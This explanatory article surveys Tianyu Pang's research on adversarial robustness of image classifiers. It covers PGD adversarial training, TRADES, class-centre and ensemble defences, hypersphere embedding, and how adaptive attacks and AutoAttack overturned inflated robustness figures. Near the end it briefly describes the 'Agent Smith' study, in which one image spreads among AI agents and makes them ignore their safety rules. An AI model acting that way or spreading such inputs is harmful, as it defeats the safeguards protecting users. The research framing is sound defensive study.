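# Tianyu Pang's research on adversarial training and robust representations

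## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and Pang's research

Tianyu Pang is a Chinese machine-learning researcher whose early work concerns adversarial robustness, the ability of an image classifier to give the right answer even after someone has tampered slightly with the image. Between 2018 and 2023, Pang and his co-authors, first at Tsinghua University in Beijing and later at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, proposed several ways to make classifiers more robust. Stronger attacks later overturned some of the early results, so the methods for measuring robustness need nearly as much explanation as the defences.

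### Small changes, wrong answers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a classifier $c$. An adversarial example is any $x'$ for which

$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(x') \neq y.$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is meant to keep the changed image looking the same to a person. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) point out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that nobody has a workable definition of "looks the same". Researchers usually use a simple distance instead.

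The usual choice is the $\ell_\infty$ distance, meaning the largest change to any single value in the image, with $\epsilon = 8/255$. A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs rescale to run from 0 to 1. Under this limit an attacker may change every value at once, each by at most 8 levels up or down, about 3% of the range. CIFAR-10, the standard test set in this field, contains images of ten kinds of object. Each image is 32 pixels square, which gives an attacker 3,072 values to adjust.

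The limit is one half of what researchers call the threat model. The other half is what the attacker knows: in the white-box case everything, including the network's weights, and in the black-box case much less. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and threat model. Ordinary networks do very badly on the second measure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% clean accuracy, and a simple one-step attack brought it down to 6.4%. (The limit there was much looser, 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, as is normal for black-and-white digits.)

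### From image to loss

Most of the network acts as a feature extractor. It turns the image $x$ into a feature vector $z$, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final classification layer. The final layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each class $k$, and computes a score $w_k \cdot z + b_k$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

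$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot z + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot z + b_j)}.$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. The standard measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at 0.01, it is about 4.6. Several of Pang's proposals change this last stage of the network, either the arrangement of the feature vectors or the loss.

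Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the image, and change the pixels to increase the loss.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the two together: it trains a model on adversarial examples crafted against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem,

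$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted $x'$ with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights so that the loss is low even on that $x'$.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the limit and repeats

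$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Each step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then sets any value beyond the limit back to the limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of 2 levels each and a limit of 8 levels. After the last step, they updated the weights on the altered image as they would on an ordinary training image.

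This could fail if the inner search got stuck at a poor local maximum, but experiments suggest that it mostly doesn't. For a handful of test images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses lay close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, but they didn't prove it, and the conjecture doesn't cover other kinds of attack.

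Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the inner search. When the same team trained on examples from the one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), at the larger limits, the networks overfitted to that attack and showed no robustness against PGD. Network size also matters, since small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class. The team's wide CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so the method provides real robustness but lowers clean accuracy by about 8 points. It is also slow. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

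### TRADES

TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, makes the exchange between the two accuracies explicit. They begin by splitting the robust error, the probability that some permitted $x'$ fools the classifier, into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}.$$

The first part is the natural error, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The second part is the boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, so a small perturbation can change their predicted class.

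A toy example shows how lowering natural error can raise robust error. The line from 0 to 1 is divided into segments of length $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100%, because every point is within $\epsilon$ of a segment with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but its robust error is also only 50%, because no attacker can change its answer. The example is rather artificial, because the small push also changes the true label, whereas a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a change of 8 levels per value.

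TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), where the weight on the second term is $\beta$ (Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$), the objective for ordinary labelled data comes to

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x') \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big) \Big].$$

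KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they agree. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change in the prediction as the image moves within the limit, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. This second term compares the network's output on $x'$ with its output on $x$ and does not use the label, so unlabelled images can contribute to it. PGD again does the inner search, starting from a tiny random perturbation of $x$ because the gradient of the divergence is zero at $x$ itself.

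Increasing $\beta$ makes predictions more stable but lowers clean accuracy. With a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\beta = 0.1$, 87.01% and 44.68% at $\beta = 1$, and 81.72% and 50.64% at $\beta = 5$. Most of the gain in robustness comes between 0.1 and 1. Going from 1 to 5 adds about 6 points of robust accuracy but loses a little over 5 points of clean accuracy, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the classifier is for.

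### Why measured robustness tends to be too high

The robust error depends on every permitted $x'$, and there are too many to test. An attack that finds a misclassified $x'$ proves that the network is not robust on that image, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and it can be far too high if the attack is weak. The Mądry network that scored 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD scored 50.0% under 7 steps and 56.1% under one-step FGSM.

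Withholding the network's weights from the attacker inflates measured robust accuracy further. When Mądry and colleagues crafted their 7-step examples on a separately trained copy of the network, robust accuracy rose from 50.0% to 64.2%. When the copy was trained only on ordinary images, robust accuracy rose to 86.0%, just below the clean accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues ran a range of white-box attacks on two TRADES models that differed only in $\beta$, all at a limit of 0.031, which is almost exactly 8/255:

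| Attack | Robust accuracy, β = 1 | Robust accuracy, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 84.41% | 81.58% |
| C&W | 84.03% | 81.24% |
| DeepFool | 59.10% | 61.38% |
| MI-FGSM | 51.26% | 57.95% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.14% | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 48.90% | 56.43% |

The models are the same in every row, but the first model's score varies by more than 35 points depending on the attack. The $\beta = 1$ model scores higher than the other under the two weakest attacks but more than 7 points lower under PGD, so comparing defences under a weak attack can rank them in the wrong order.

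The worst errors come from gradient masking, where a defence seems robust only because the gradients that an attack follows have become uninformative. For example, if a defence rounds off pixel values before classifying an image, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to move in, although adversarial examples are as plentiful as before. Random steps inside the network can cause similar trouble, as can a softmax so confident that the loss barely changes. The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, which might replace the rounding with a smooth approximation or average the gradient over many random draws. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner built such attacks against several newly published defences. Zhang and colleagues list five of these defences on CIFAR-10 with their remaining robust accuracy: 0%, 0%, 5%, 9% and 15%,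 the last under a perturbation limit half the usual size. In the same list the Mądry network kept 47.04% under PGD, and that contrast did much to make adversarial training the standard defence.

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two teams attacking the same defence may get different results. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, is a fixed set of four strong attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses, a third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth uses no gradients, which helps to expose gradient masking. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that started the same year, ranks robust image classifiers mainly by AutoAttack under common perturbation limits, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It accepts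 only models suited to a fixed test, which excludes those that rely on randomness, for example. A low score under AutoAttack shows that a model is not robust, but because AutoAttack is not adaptive, a high score can still fall when someone designs an attack for that particular defence.

### Pang's path and the order of the papers

Pang earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and physics from Tsinghua in 2017 and a doctorate in computer science there in 2022, supervised by Jun Zhu in the TSAIL machine-learning group. He worked on both attacks and defences from the start. In 2017 his team won all three tracks, two for attacks and one for defence, of a competition at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. He also co-authored the paper that introduced MI-FGSM, the momentum-based attack in the table above.

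The dates in Tianyu Pang's entry in dblp, an online computer science bibliography, show two phases in the work on defences. The defences published from 2018 to early 2020 were meant to work without adversarial training. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (February 2018) fixes widely spaced class centres for the feature vectors. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (January 2019) trains several networks together so that their wrong answers differ. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (May 2019) returns to widely spaced class centres with a different loss.

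From February 2020, Pang's main line of work was improving adversarial training. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* normalises the features and the final layer's weights, and *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (October 2020) compares training settings that earlier papers had left uncontrolled. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (February 2022) redefines the robust error. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (February 2023) adds training images made by diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Zhu Jun co-authored all these papers except the last, which came from Wuhan University and Sea AI Lab, where Pang had become a senior research scientist.

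By then Pang's interests were moving to language models and multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Pang's early work on these models still involved adversarial examples. A 2023 paper tested how easily altered images mislead large vision-language models, and a 2024 paper, *Agent Smith*, studied how a single image could spread through a population of AI agents and make them ignore their safety rules. The most recent robustness and safety papers in ML Anthology's *Pang, Tianyu*, a list of conference and journal papers, are from NeurIPS 2025. One attacks closed-source multimodal models with adversarial inputs, and another is about keeping language models safe as new attacks appear. The list's 2026 entries are about reasoning, video and training methods.

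In January 2026 Pang left for the Chinese technology company Tencent. *Another Young Scientist Joins Tencent as Principal Scientist of Hunyuan* (Sun, 2026) reported that he was joining the team behind the company's Hunyuan models. KrASIA's *Tencent hires Pang Tianyu for Hunyuan* described his job as leading reinforcement learning for multimodal models, at first mainly generative ones. The team's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, lists work on making that kind of training more stable. On 2 November 2026 DoNews' *消息称腾讯混元强化学习负责人庞天宇离职* cited unnamed sources saying that he had left Tencent, most likely to start a company.

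## Defences from class centres and diverse ensembles, and how they were re-tested

Pang and his co-authors hoped that their first defences would make models robust with little more computation than ordinary training needs. Stronger attacks later removed almost all of the measured gain in robustness.

### Spacing out the class centres

In *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) replaced the learned final layer with a fixed centre $\mu_k$ for each class $k$. The designer calculates these points in feature space before training. When the classes are equally common, the network gives class $k$ a probability proportional to $\exp(-\|z-\mu_k\|^2/2)$, where $z$ is the input's feature vector, so it predicts the class with the nearest centre. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy and updates only the feature extractor.

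To decide where the centres should go, the three authors assumed that the feature vectors of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around its centre, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Take two classes whose centres are a distance $\Delta$ apart. The boundary between them is the flat surface halfway along the line that joins the centres, at right angles to it. Only a vector's position along that line affects its distance from the boundary. For vectors of the first class, the signed distance therefore has mean $\Delta/2$ and standard deviation 1, and the expected distance regardless of sign is

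$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\, e^{-\Delta^2/8} + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\big[1 - 2\Phi(-\tfrac{\Delta}{2})\big],$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$. The derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $\tfrac12[1-2\Phi(-\Delta/2)]$, which is never negative, so moving the centres apart never reduces the expected distance. The formula also counts vectors that are already on the wrong side of the boundary, but there are hardly any of these when the centres are far apart. Above $\Delta = 10$ it is almost exactly $\Delta/2$.

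The closest pair of classes is the weak point, so Pang and colleagues measured robustness by half the smallest gap between centres. Anyone could enlarge that gap by scaling everything up, so they fixed the largest squared length of any centre at $C$ and required the centres to sum to zero. With $L$ classes ($L$ here is a number, not the loss),

$$\tfrac12 \min_{i \neq j} \Delta_{ij} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{LC}{2(L-1)}}.$$

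The proof is short. The smallest squared gap cannot exceed the average squared gap. For centres that sum to zero, that average is $\frac{2}{L-1}\sum_k\|\mu_k\|^2$, which is at most $\frac{2LC}{L-1}$, and half the square root of this is the bound. Equality requires every centre to have squared length $C$ and every gap to be the same, which means

$$\mu_i \cdot \mu_j = -\frac{C}{L-1} \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

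The class centres are the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. For $L$ classes, the feature vector needs at least $L-1$ numbers to fit this arrangement.

CIFAR-10 has $L = 10$ classes, and cross-validation on the training set favoured $C = 100$. With these values, every centre is 10 units from the origin and about 14.9 from every other centre. The bound is $\sqrt{1000/18} \approx 7.45$, so if the Gaussian assumption held, a typical feature vector would be more than seven standard deviations from the boundary with any other class.

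### From features to pixels

The bound applies to feature vectors, but an attacker changes pixels. Pang and colleagues expected robustness in feature space to carry over to images but did not prove that it would, and it might not. Multiplying every feature vector and every centre by ten, for example, makes all distances in feature space ten times larger, but each image keeps the same nearest centre, so exactly the same altered images fool the classifier. Robustness depends on the distance to the boundary relative to how fast the features move as the pixels change, and the training loss doesn't limit that speed. A network could put every training image close to the right centre and still map a copy that differs by 8 levels in each pixel value close to a wrong one.

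The experiments used a ResNet-32. The fixed centres raised the clean error on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 7.13% to 8.04%, and the robust accuracies looked extraordinary:

| Attack | Ordinary network, ε = 0.04 | Fixed centres, ε = 0.04 | Ordinary network, ε = 0.20 | Fixed centres, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 20.0% | 91.3% | 10.7% | 89.5% |
| BIM (iterative) | 5.5% | 91.2% | 4.2% | 89.7% |
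| ILCM (iterative, targeted) | 0.2% | 70.0% | 0.6% | 31.2% |

BIM is essentially PGD without the random starting point. A limit of 0.04 is about 10 levels out of 255, and 0.20 is 51 levels, a change that anyone can see. Yet the fivefold increase reduced accuracy under BIM by only 1.5 points. A large enough change defeats any classifier, so a drop this small is a warning sign of gradient masking.

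The ILCM result in the last row of the table is stronger evidence. ILCM pushes the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, under the same limit as BIM. At 0.20, it left only 31.2% of the images correctly classified, so BIM had failed to find most of the adversarial examples.

The C&W attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of working within a fixed limit, succeeded on nearly every image. Against the new network it needed an average distortion of 2.80 on the 0–255 scale, about four times the 0.67 it needed against the ordinary network. Pang and colleagues took this as confirmation of the theory. But an average distortion of under 3 levels is hard to reconcile with 90% accuracy at 51 levels, even given that C&W can change a few values by much more than the average.

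The group's next paper on class centres includes the 2018 method in a comparison at the standard perturbation limit of 8/255. The method's accuracy was 9.7% under 50 steps of untargeted PGD, compared with 3.6% for an ordinary network, and at most 1% under targeted PGD.

### The center loss

That paper, by Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, kept the centres and replaced the loss. Because all the centres have the same length, the 2018 probabilities reduce to a softmax over the scores $z \cdot \mu_k$. The cross-entropy depends only on how far the correct score is ahead of the others. It therefore keeps falling as a feature vector moves outwards in the direction of its centre, even after the vector has passed the centre. The Max-Mahalanobis center loss drops the softmax from training and uses the squared distance to the correct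 centre,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MMC}}(z, y) = \tfrac12 \|z - \mu_y\|^2,$$

which is lowest at the centre itself and so pulls the features of each class into a tight cluster.

The case for tight clusters rests on a 2018 result by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, who showed that robust learning can need far more training examples than ordinary learning. Collecting more images is expensive. Pang and colleagues proposed packing the existing ones more densely in feature space, so that each would have enough neighbours for the network to learn from. They defined sample density as the number of training vectors in a small region divided by the region's volume. Under the center loss, vectors with a loss near $\ell$ lie in a thin shell of radius $\sqrt{2\ell}$ around their centre, and the density comes to

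$$\mathrm{SD}(z) \propto \frac{N_k \, p_k(\ell)}{\ell^{(d-1)/2}},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training images in class $k$, $p_k(\ell)$ describes how common a loss of $\ell$ is among them, and $d$ is the length of the feature vector. The shell shrinks as training lowers the loss, which pushes the density up. Under a softmax loss, the corresponding count includes only images that share both a correct class and a strongest rival class. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that makes 500 images on average instead of 5,000.

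However, packing the features more densely does not add images, and the step from features to pixels is as unresolved as it was in 2018.

The reported results were more modest than those of 2018, and more believable. Clean accuracy was 92.7%, against 92.9% with cross-entropy. Under 50 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255, accuracy was 24.8%, against 3.6% with cross-entropy. It was 18.4% with randomly placed centres of the same length, so the wide spacing accounted for about 6 points of the gain. A deeper network, ResNet-110, reached 31.4%. Pang and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Accuracy fell from about 57% to 37% as they increased the number of samples per estimate. Because this brought accuracy closer to the PGD figures, they took it as evidence against gradient masking.

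### Ensembles whose wrong answers differ

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. It often gives little protection, because an image that fools one network tends to fool similar ones too. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained the networks together to agree on the right class but disagree about the wrong ones.

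Let $F^k$ be the list of probabilities from member $k$. Delete the entry for the correct class, scale the rest to length 1, and call the result $f^k$. With $K$ members, these vectors form the columns of a matrix $M$, and the diversity is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(M^\top M).$$

Geometrically, this is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two members it equals $\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their vectors: 0 if they divide the wrong-class probability in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no wrong class in common. Training minimises

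$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log F^k_y \;-\; \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\bar F) \;-\; \beta \log \mathrm{ED},$$

where $\bar F$ is the average prediction and $\mathcal{H}$ is its entropy, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. The last two terms make up the adaptive diversity-promoting regulariser. (The weight $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in TRADES.)

The entropy term is necessary because diversity is scaled to depend on how a member divides its wrong-class probability, not on the total, which the cross-entropy pushes towards zero. Pang and colleagues proved that without the entropy term, the best solution is for every member to put probability 1 on the correct class, whatever the value of $\beta$, leaving no wrong-class predictions to diversify. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes so that the diversity term can affect how it is distributed.

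For example, suppose an ensemble of three members classifies a picture of a dog, with ten classes to choose from. At an optimum, each member might give 0.7 to "dog" and 0.1 to each of three wrong classes. These could be car, frog and ship for the first member, plane, truck and cat for the second, and bird, deer and horse for the third. No two members share a wrong class, so the three vectors are at right angles and the diversity is 1. The average prediction is 0.7 for "dog" and about 0.033 for each other class. In the formula for the optimum, 0.7 corresponds to $\alpha \approx 1.4$. The experiments used $\alpha = 2$, for which the optimal probability is closer to 0.59.

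If an attacker pushes the first member towards "frog", the other two should keep the average prediction at "dog". This helps against an attacker who targets one member at a time, but a white-box attacker can follow the gradient of the average and shift all three predictions together. The regulariser also shapes only the predictions on unaltered images.

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three ResNet-20s trained with both the entropy and diversity terms kept 48.4% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD at $\epsilon = 0.01$, against 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. Clean error fell slightly, from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each member did worse on its own. Training took only about 10% longer. The entropy term alone raised accuracy under attack to 43.2%, about four-fifths of the gain, and the explicit diversity term added only the other 5 points. Diversity could still be the cause of the whole gain, since the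 entropy term also made the members more diverse.

### The re-tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the measured robustness of every one. Three were from Pang's group, including the center loss, which Tramèr and colleagues chose partly because it was a strengthened version of the 2018 network. They did not include the 2018 network itself.

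| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Limit | Original figure | After the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center loss | 0.031 | about 24% | under 0.5% |
| Diverse ensemble | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |

The ensemble result is more striking because its perturbation limit of 0.01 is less than a third of the usual one. The third defence, Mixup Inference, averages predictions over blends of the input with other images. Its accuracy fell from roughly 57% to 43.9% when re-tested, barely above the 42.5% that the same adversarially trained network achieved without it.

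The two main failures had different causes. With the center loss, standard attacks worked poorly because they try to increase the cross-entropy, which was almost flat. Tramèr and colleagues found that the correct class typically had a score near 0 and the others had scores near −200, far enough apart to cause this flatness. The wide spacing between class centres probably produces the gap in scores, since the squared distance between two centres is about 222. An attack on the distances that the classifier compares avoided this problem.

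The original attacks on the ensemble stopped too early. PGD did not converge in ten steps, and several of the other attacks were similar enough to PGD that they would fail for the same reason. Running PGD to convergence cut accuracy to about 10%, and combining repeated runs with a different kind of attack reduced it to zero. Tramèr and colleagues had been suspicious partly because the ensemble seemed to beat an adversarially trained one. In the original tables, it does so under BIM at a perturbation size of 0.02 (31.0% against 27.8%) but not under PGD (30.4% against 32.8%).

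Tramèr and colleagues write that the original center-loss evaluation was not adaptive and that its attacks maximised cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues write that they replaced cross-entropy with objectives based on the center loss, and their appendix lists one nearly the same as the objective in the re-test. The released code may explain part of the disagreement. In the group's repository, P2333's *Max-Mahalanobis Training*, users have to edit the attack library by hand to run an adaptive attack, because the default attack uses cross-entropy. Even if the evaluation was adaptive in design, it missed nearly all the adversarial examples.

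Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences before publication. All of them acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply. The code repository contains no rebuttal from Pang's group. Tramèr's team wrote that some version of these ideas might still improve robustness, but that showing this would take a strong adaptive evaluation.

### The center loss with adversarial training

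Croce and Hein tested the center loss separately in their paper on AutoAttack, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). A network trained with the center loss alone had a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 0.00%. AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD left accuracy at 89.48%, while its other version of PGD brought it to zero. Overestimates were common at the time. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper for 48 of 49 models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them.

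Models trained with both the center loss and adversarial training remain robust, though less so than first reported. Pang and colleagues measured 55.0% accuracy under PGD, against 53.9% for adversarial training with cross-entropy. AutoAttack reduced the 55.0% to 43.48%, so PGD had overestimated the model's robustness by 11.5 points, far more than the 1.1-point advantage over cross-entropy. In April 2026 RobustBench ranked the model 81st of 99 on CIFAR-10, with 80.89% clean accuracy. The Mądry network was two places higher, with 44.04% robust and 87.14% clean accuracy, but it is much larger, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the center loss. The group's next method based on the geometry of feature vectors, hypersphere embedding, was an addition to adversarial training.

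## Improving adversarial training: normalised features and training settings

In 2020 Pang's group published two papers on improving adversarial training. One changes the network's last layer, and the other measures how much robust accuracy depends on routine training settings. The second paper's results make many earlier comparisons, including some of the group's own, hard to trust.

### Hypersphere embedding

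Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, start from the scores that the final layer computes. Without the offset $b_k$, the score of class $k$ is

$$w_k \cdot z = \|w_k\| \, \|z\| \cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of that class.

The length of an image's feature vector affects the loss but not the predicted class. Suppose two images have feature vectors that point in the same direction but have lengths 1 and 10. If the weight vectors have length 1 and the cosine is 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat", the first image scores 0.8 and 0.6, and the second scores 8 and 6. The network predicts "dog" both times. But if these are the only two classes, the probability of "dog" is 55% for the first image and 88% for the second, and the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.13.

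This matters for the attack as well as for learning. The lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival $j$ is $\|w_y - w_j\| \, \|z\| \cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $z$ and $w_y - w_j$. The rival overtakes when $\cos\varphi$ drops below zero. By the product rule, the gradient of the lead is proportional to

$$\cos\varphi \, \nabla\|z\| + \|z\| \, \nabla\cos\varphi.$$

An attacker who follows this gradient uses part of each step to shorten the feature vector, which cannot change the predicted class. In training, the same formula holds for the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The network can lower its loss by lengthening the features of images it already classifies correctly, although it would be better to turn the features of harder images (mostly adversarial ones) towards the right class.

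Hypersphere embedding removes both lengths. Feature normalisation divides $z$ by its length, weight normalisation divides each $w_k$ by its length, and the offsets disappear, so the score of class $k$ is simply $\cos\theta_k$. All the vectors now lie on a sphere of radius 1, hence the name. Training also subtracts an angular margin $m$ from the correct class:

$$\mathcal{L}^m = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}.$$

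The experiments on CIFAR-10 used $s = 15$ and $m = 0.2$. The scale $s$ is needed because cosines only range from −1 to 1, so with ten classes and no scale, the correct class could never get a probability above about 45%. In the example, the margin lowers the correct class's cosine from 0.8 to 0.6, so "dog" and "cat" tie and the loss stays at 0.69 although the answer is right. Training therefore keeps pushing the two classes apart. The technique comes from face recognition. Unlike the center loss, it lets the network learn the class directions.

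An untargeted attack makes a model mistake dogs for cats far more often than for planes, so adversarial training repeatedly adjusts the weight vectors of similar classes. Weight normalisation also stops these vectors from swinging back and forth by fixing their lengths.

Pang and colleagues found direct evidence for the argument about attacks when they attacked an ordinarily trained network and normalised the features only inside the attack. Two steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 33.75%, compared with 50.37% without normalisation. Normalisation adds very little training time, lengthening one fast training run from 11.38 to 11.48 minutes.

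### How large the gain is

These are the main CIFAR-10 results, all with the same wide network (WRN-34-10) and a limit of 0.031:

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Feature attack | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-based | 86.75% | 53.97% | 51.63% | 52.38% | 51.23% |
| PGD-based, with embedding | 86.19% | 59.36% | 57.59% | 52.88% | 54.45% |
| TRADES | 84.62% | 56.48% | 54.84% | 55.09% | 53.58% |
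| TRADES, with embedding | 84.88% | 62.02% | 60.75% | 58.13% | 53.50% |

The feature attack works on the feature vector instead of the class probabilities, and FAB, which is part of AutoAttack, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The embedding adds more than 5 points to both PGD-based training and TRADES under a 20-step PGD attack. But an attacker can choose the attack, so the lowest figure in each row matters most. That figure rises from 51.23% to 52.88% for PGD-based training and falls slightly for TRADES, from 53.58% to 53.50%.

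One NeurIPS reviewer of *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) put the worst-case improvement at about 1 point and warned that changing the scores can make PGD weaker without making the network more robust. The reviewer said that dividing the last layer's weights by a large constant might have this effect.

The likely mechanism is that PGD's gradient sums one term for each wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. Suppose the nearest rival has a cosine of 0.5 and the other eight wrong classes have −0.1. If the attack uses the bare cosines, the nearest rival gets only about 19% of the total weight, and most of the rest goes to classes that the attack has little chance of reaching. If the attack multiplies the cosines by 15, as training does, the nearest rival gets 99.9%.

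Pang and colleagues ran this second kind of attack, with the scale and margin included. Accuracy for PGD-based training with the embedding fell to 55.25% under 20 steps and 52.54% under 500, and its advantage over the plain network shrank from more than 5 points to 1.3 and 0.9. Their ablation fits the same explanation. Under ordinary PGD, feature normalisation alone gave 54.46% and weight normalisation alone 53.93%, close to the plain network's 53.97%. Using the two together, which removes both lengths and keeps the scores between −1 and 1, gave 58.95%.

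Attacks that depend less on scale show smaller gains or none. Under the black-box attack SPSA, accuracy was 65.97% with the embedding and 65.67% without it. Croce and Hein, who introduced FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), wrote that it uses only the gradient's direction, not its size. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022), Xu, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores of a TRADES network by constants between a thousandth and a thousand. Every prediction on unaltered images stayed the same, but accuracy under PGD changed markedly. They suggested that this instability may explain the embedding's results under PGD.

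On AutoAttack, the fairest measure, the original paper reports accuracies of 53.16% for WRN-34-10 and 53.74% for WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide, but it gives no results for matching networks without the embedding. The group's next paper includes results for plain networks of the same sizes, trained with the same weight decay. Two other teams also made comparisons. The second was Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations*.

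| AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Without embedding | With embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, PGD-based, WRN-34-10 | 52.19% | 53.16% |
| Pang and colleagues, PGD-based, WRN-34-20 | 53.26% | 53.74% |
| Xu and colleagues, TRADES, ResNet-18 | 50.06% | 49.86% |
| Fakorede and colleagues, PGD-based, WRN-34-10 | 51.80% | 51.65% |
| Fakorede and colleagues, TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 53.06% | 52.11% |

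So the real gain on CIFAR-10 is probably at most one percentage point, and the embedding may lower robustness when combined with TRADES. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the same pair of networks scored 55.23% and 61.45% under PGD, but AutoAttack shows that this 6-point rise is illusory.

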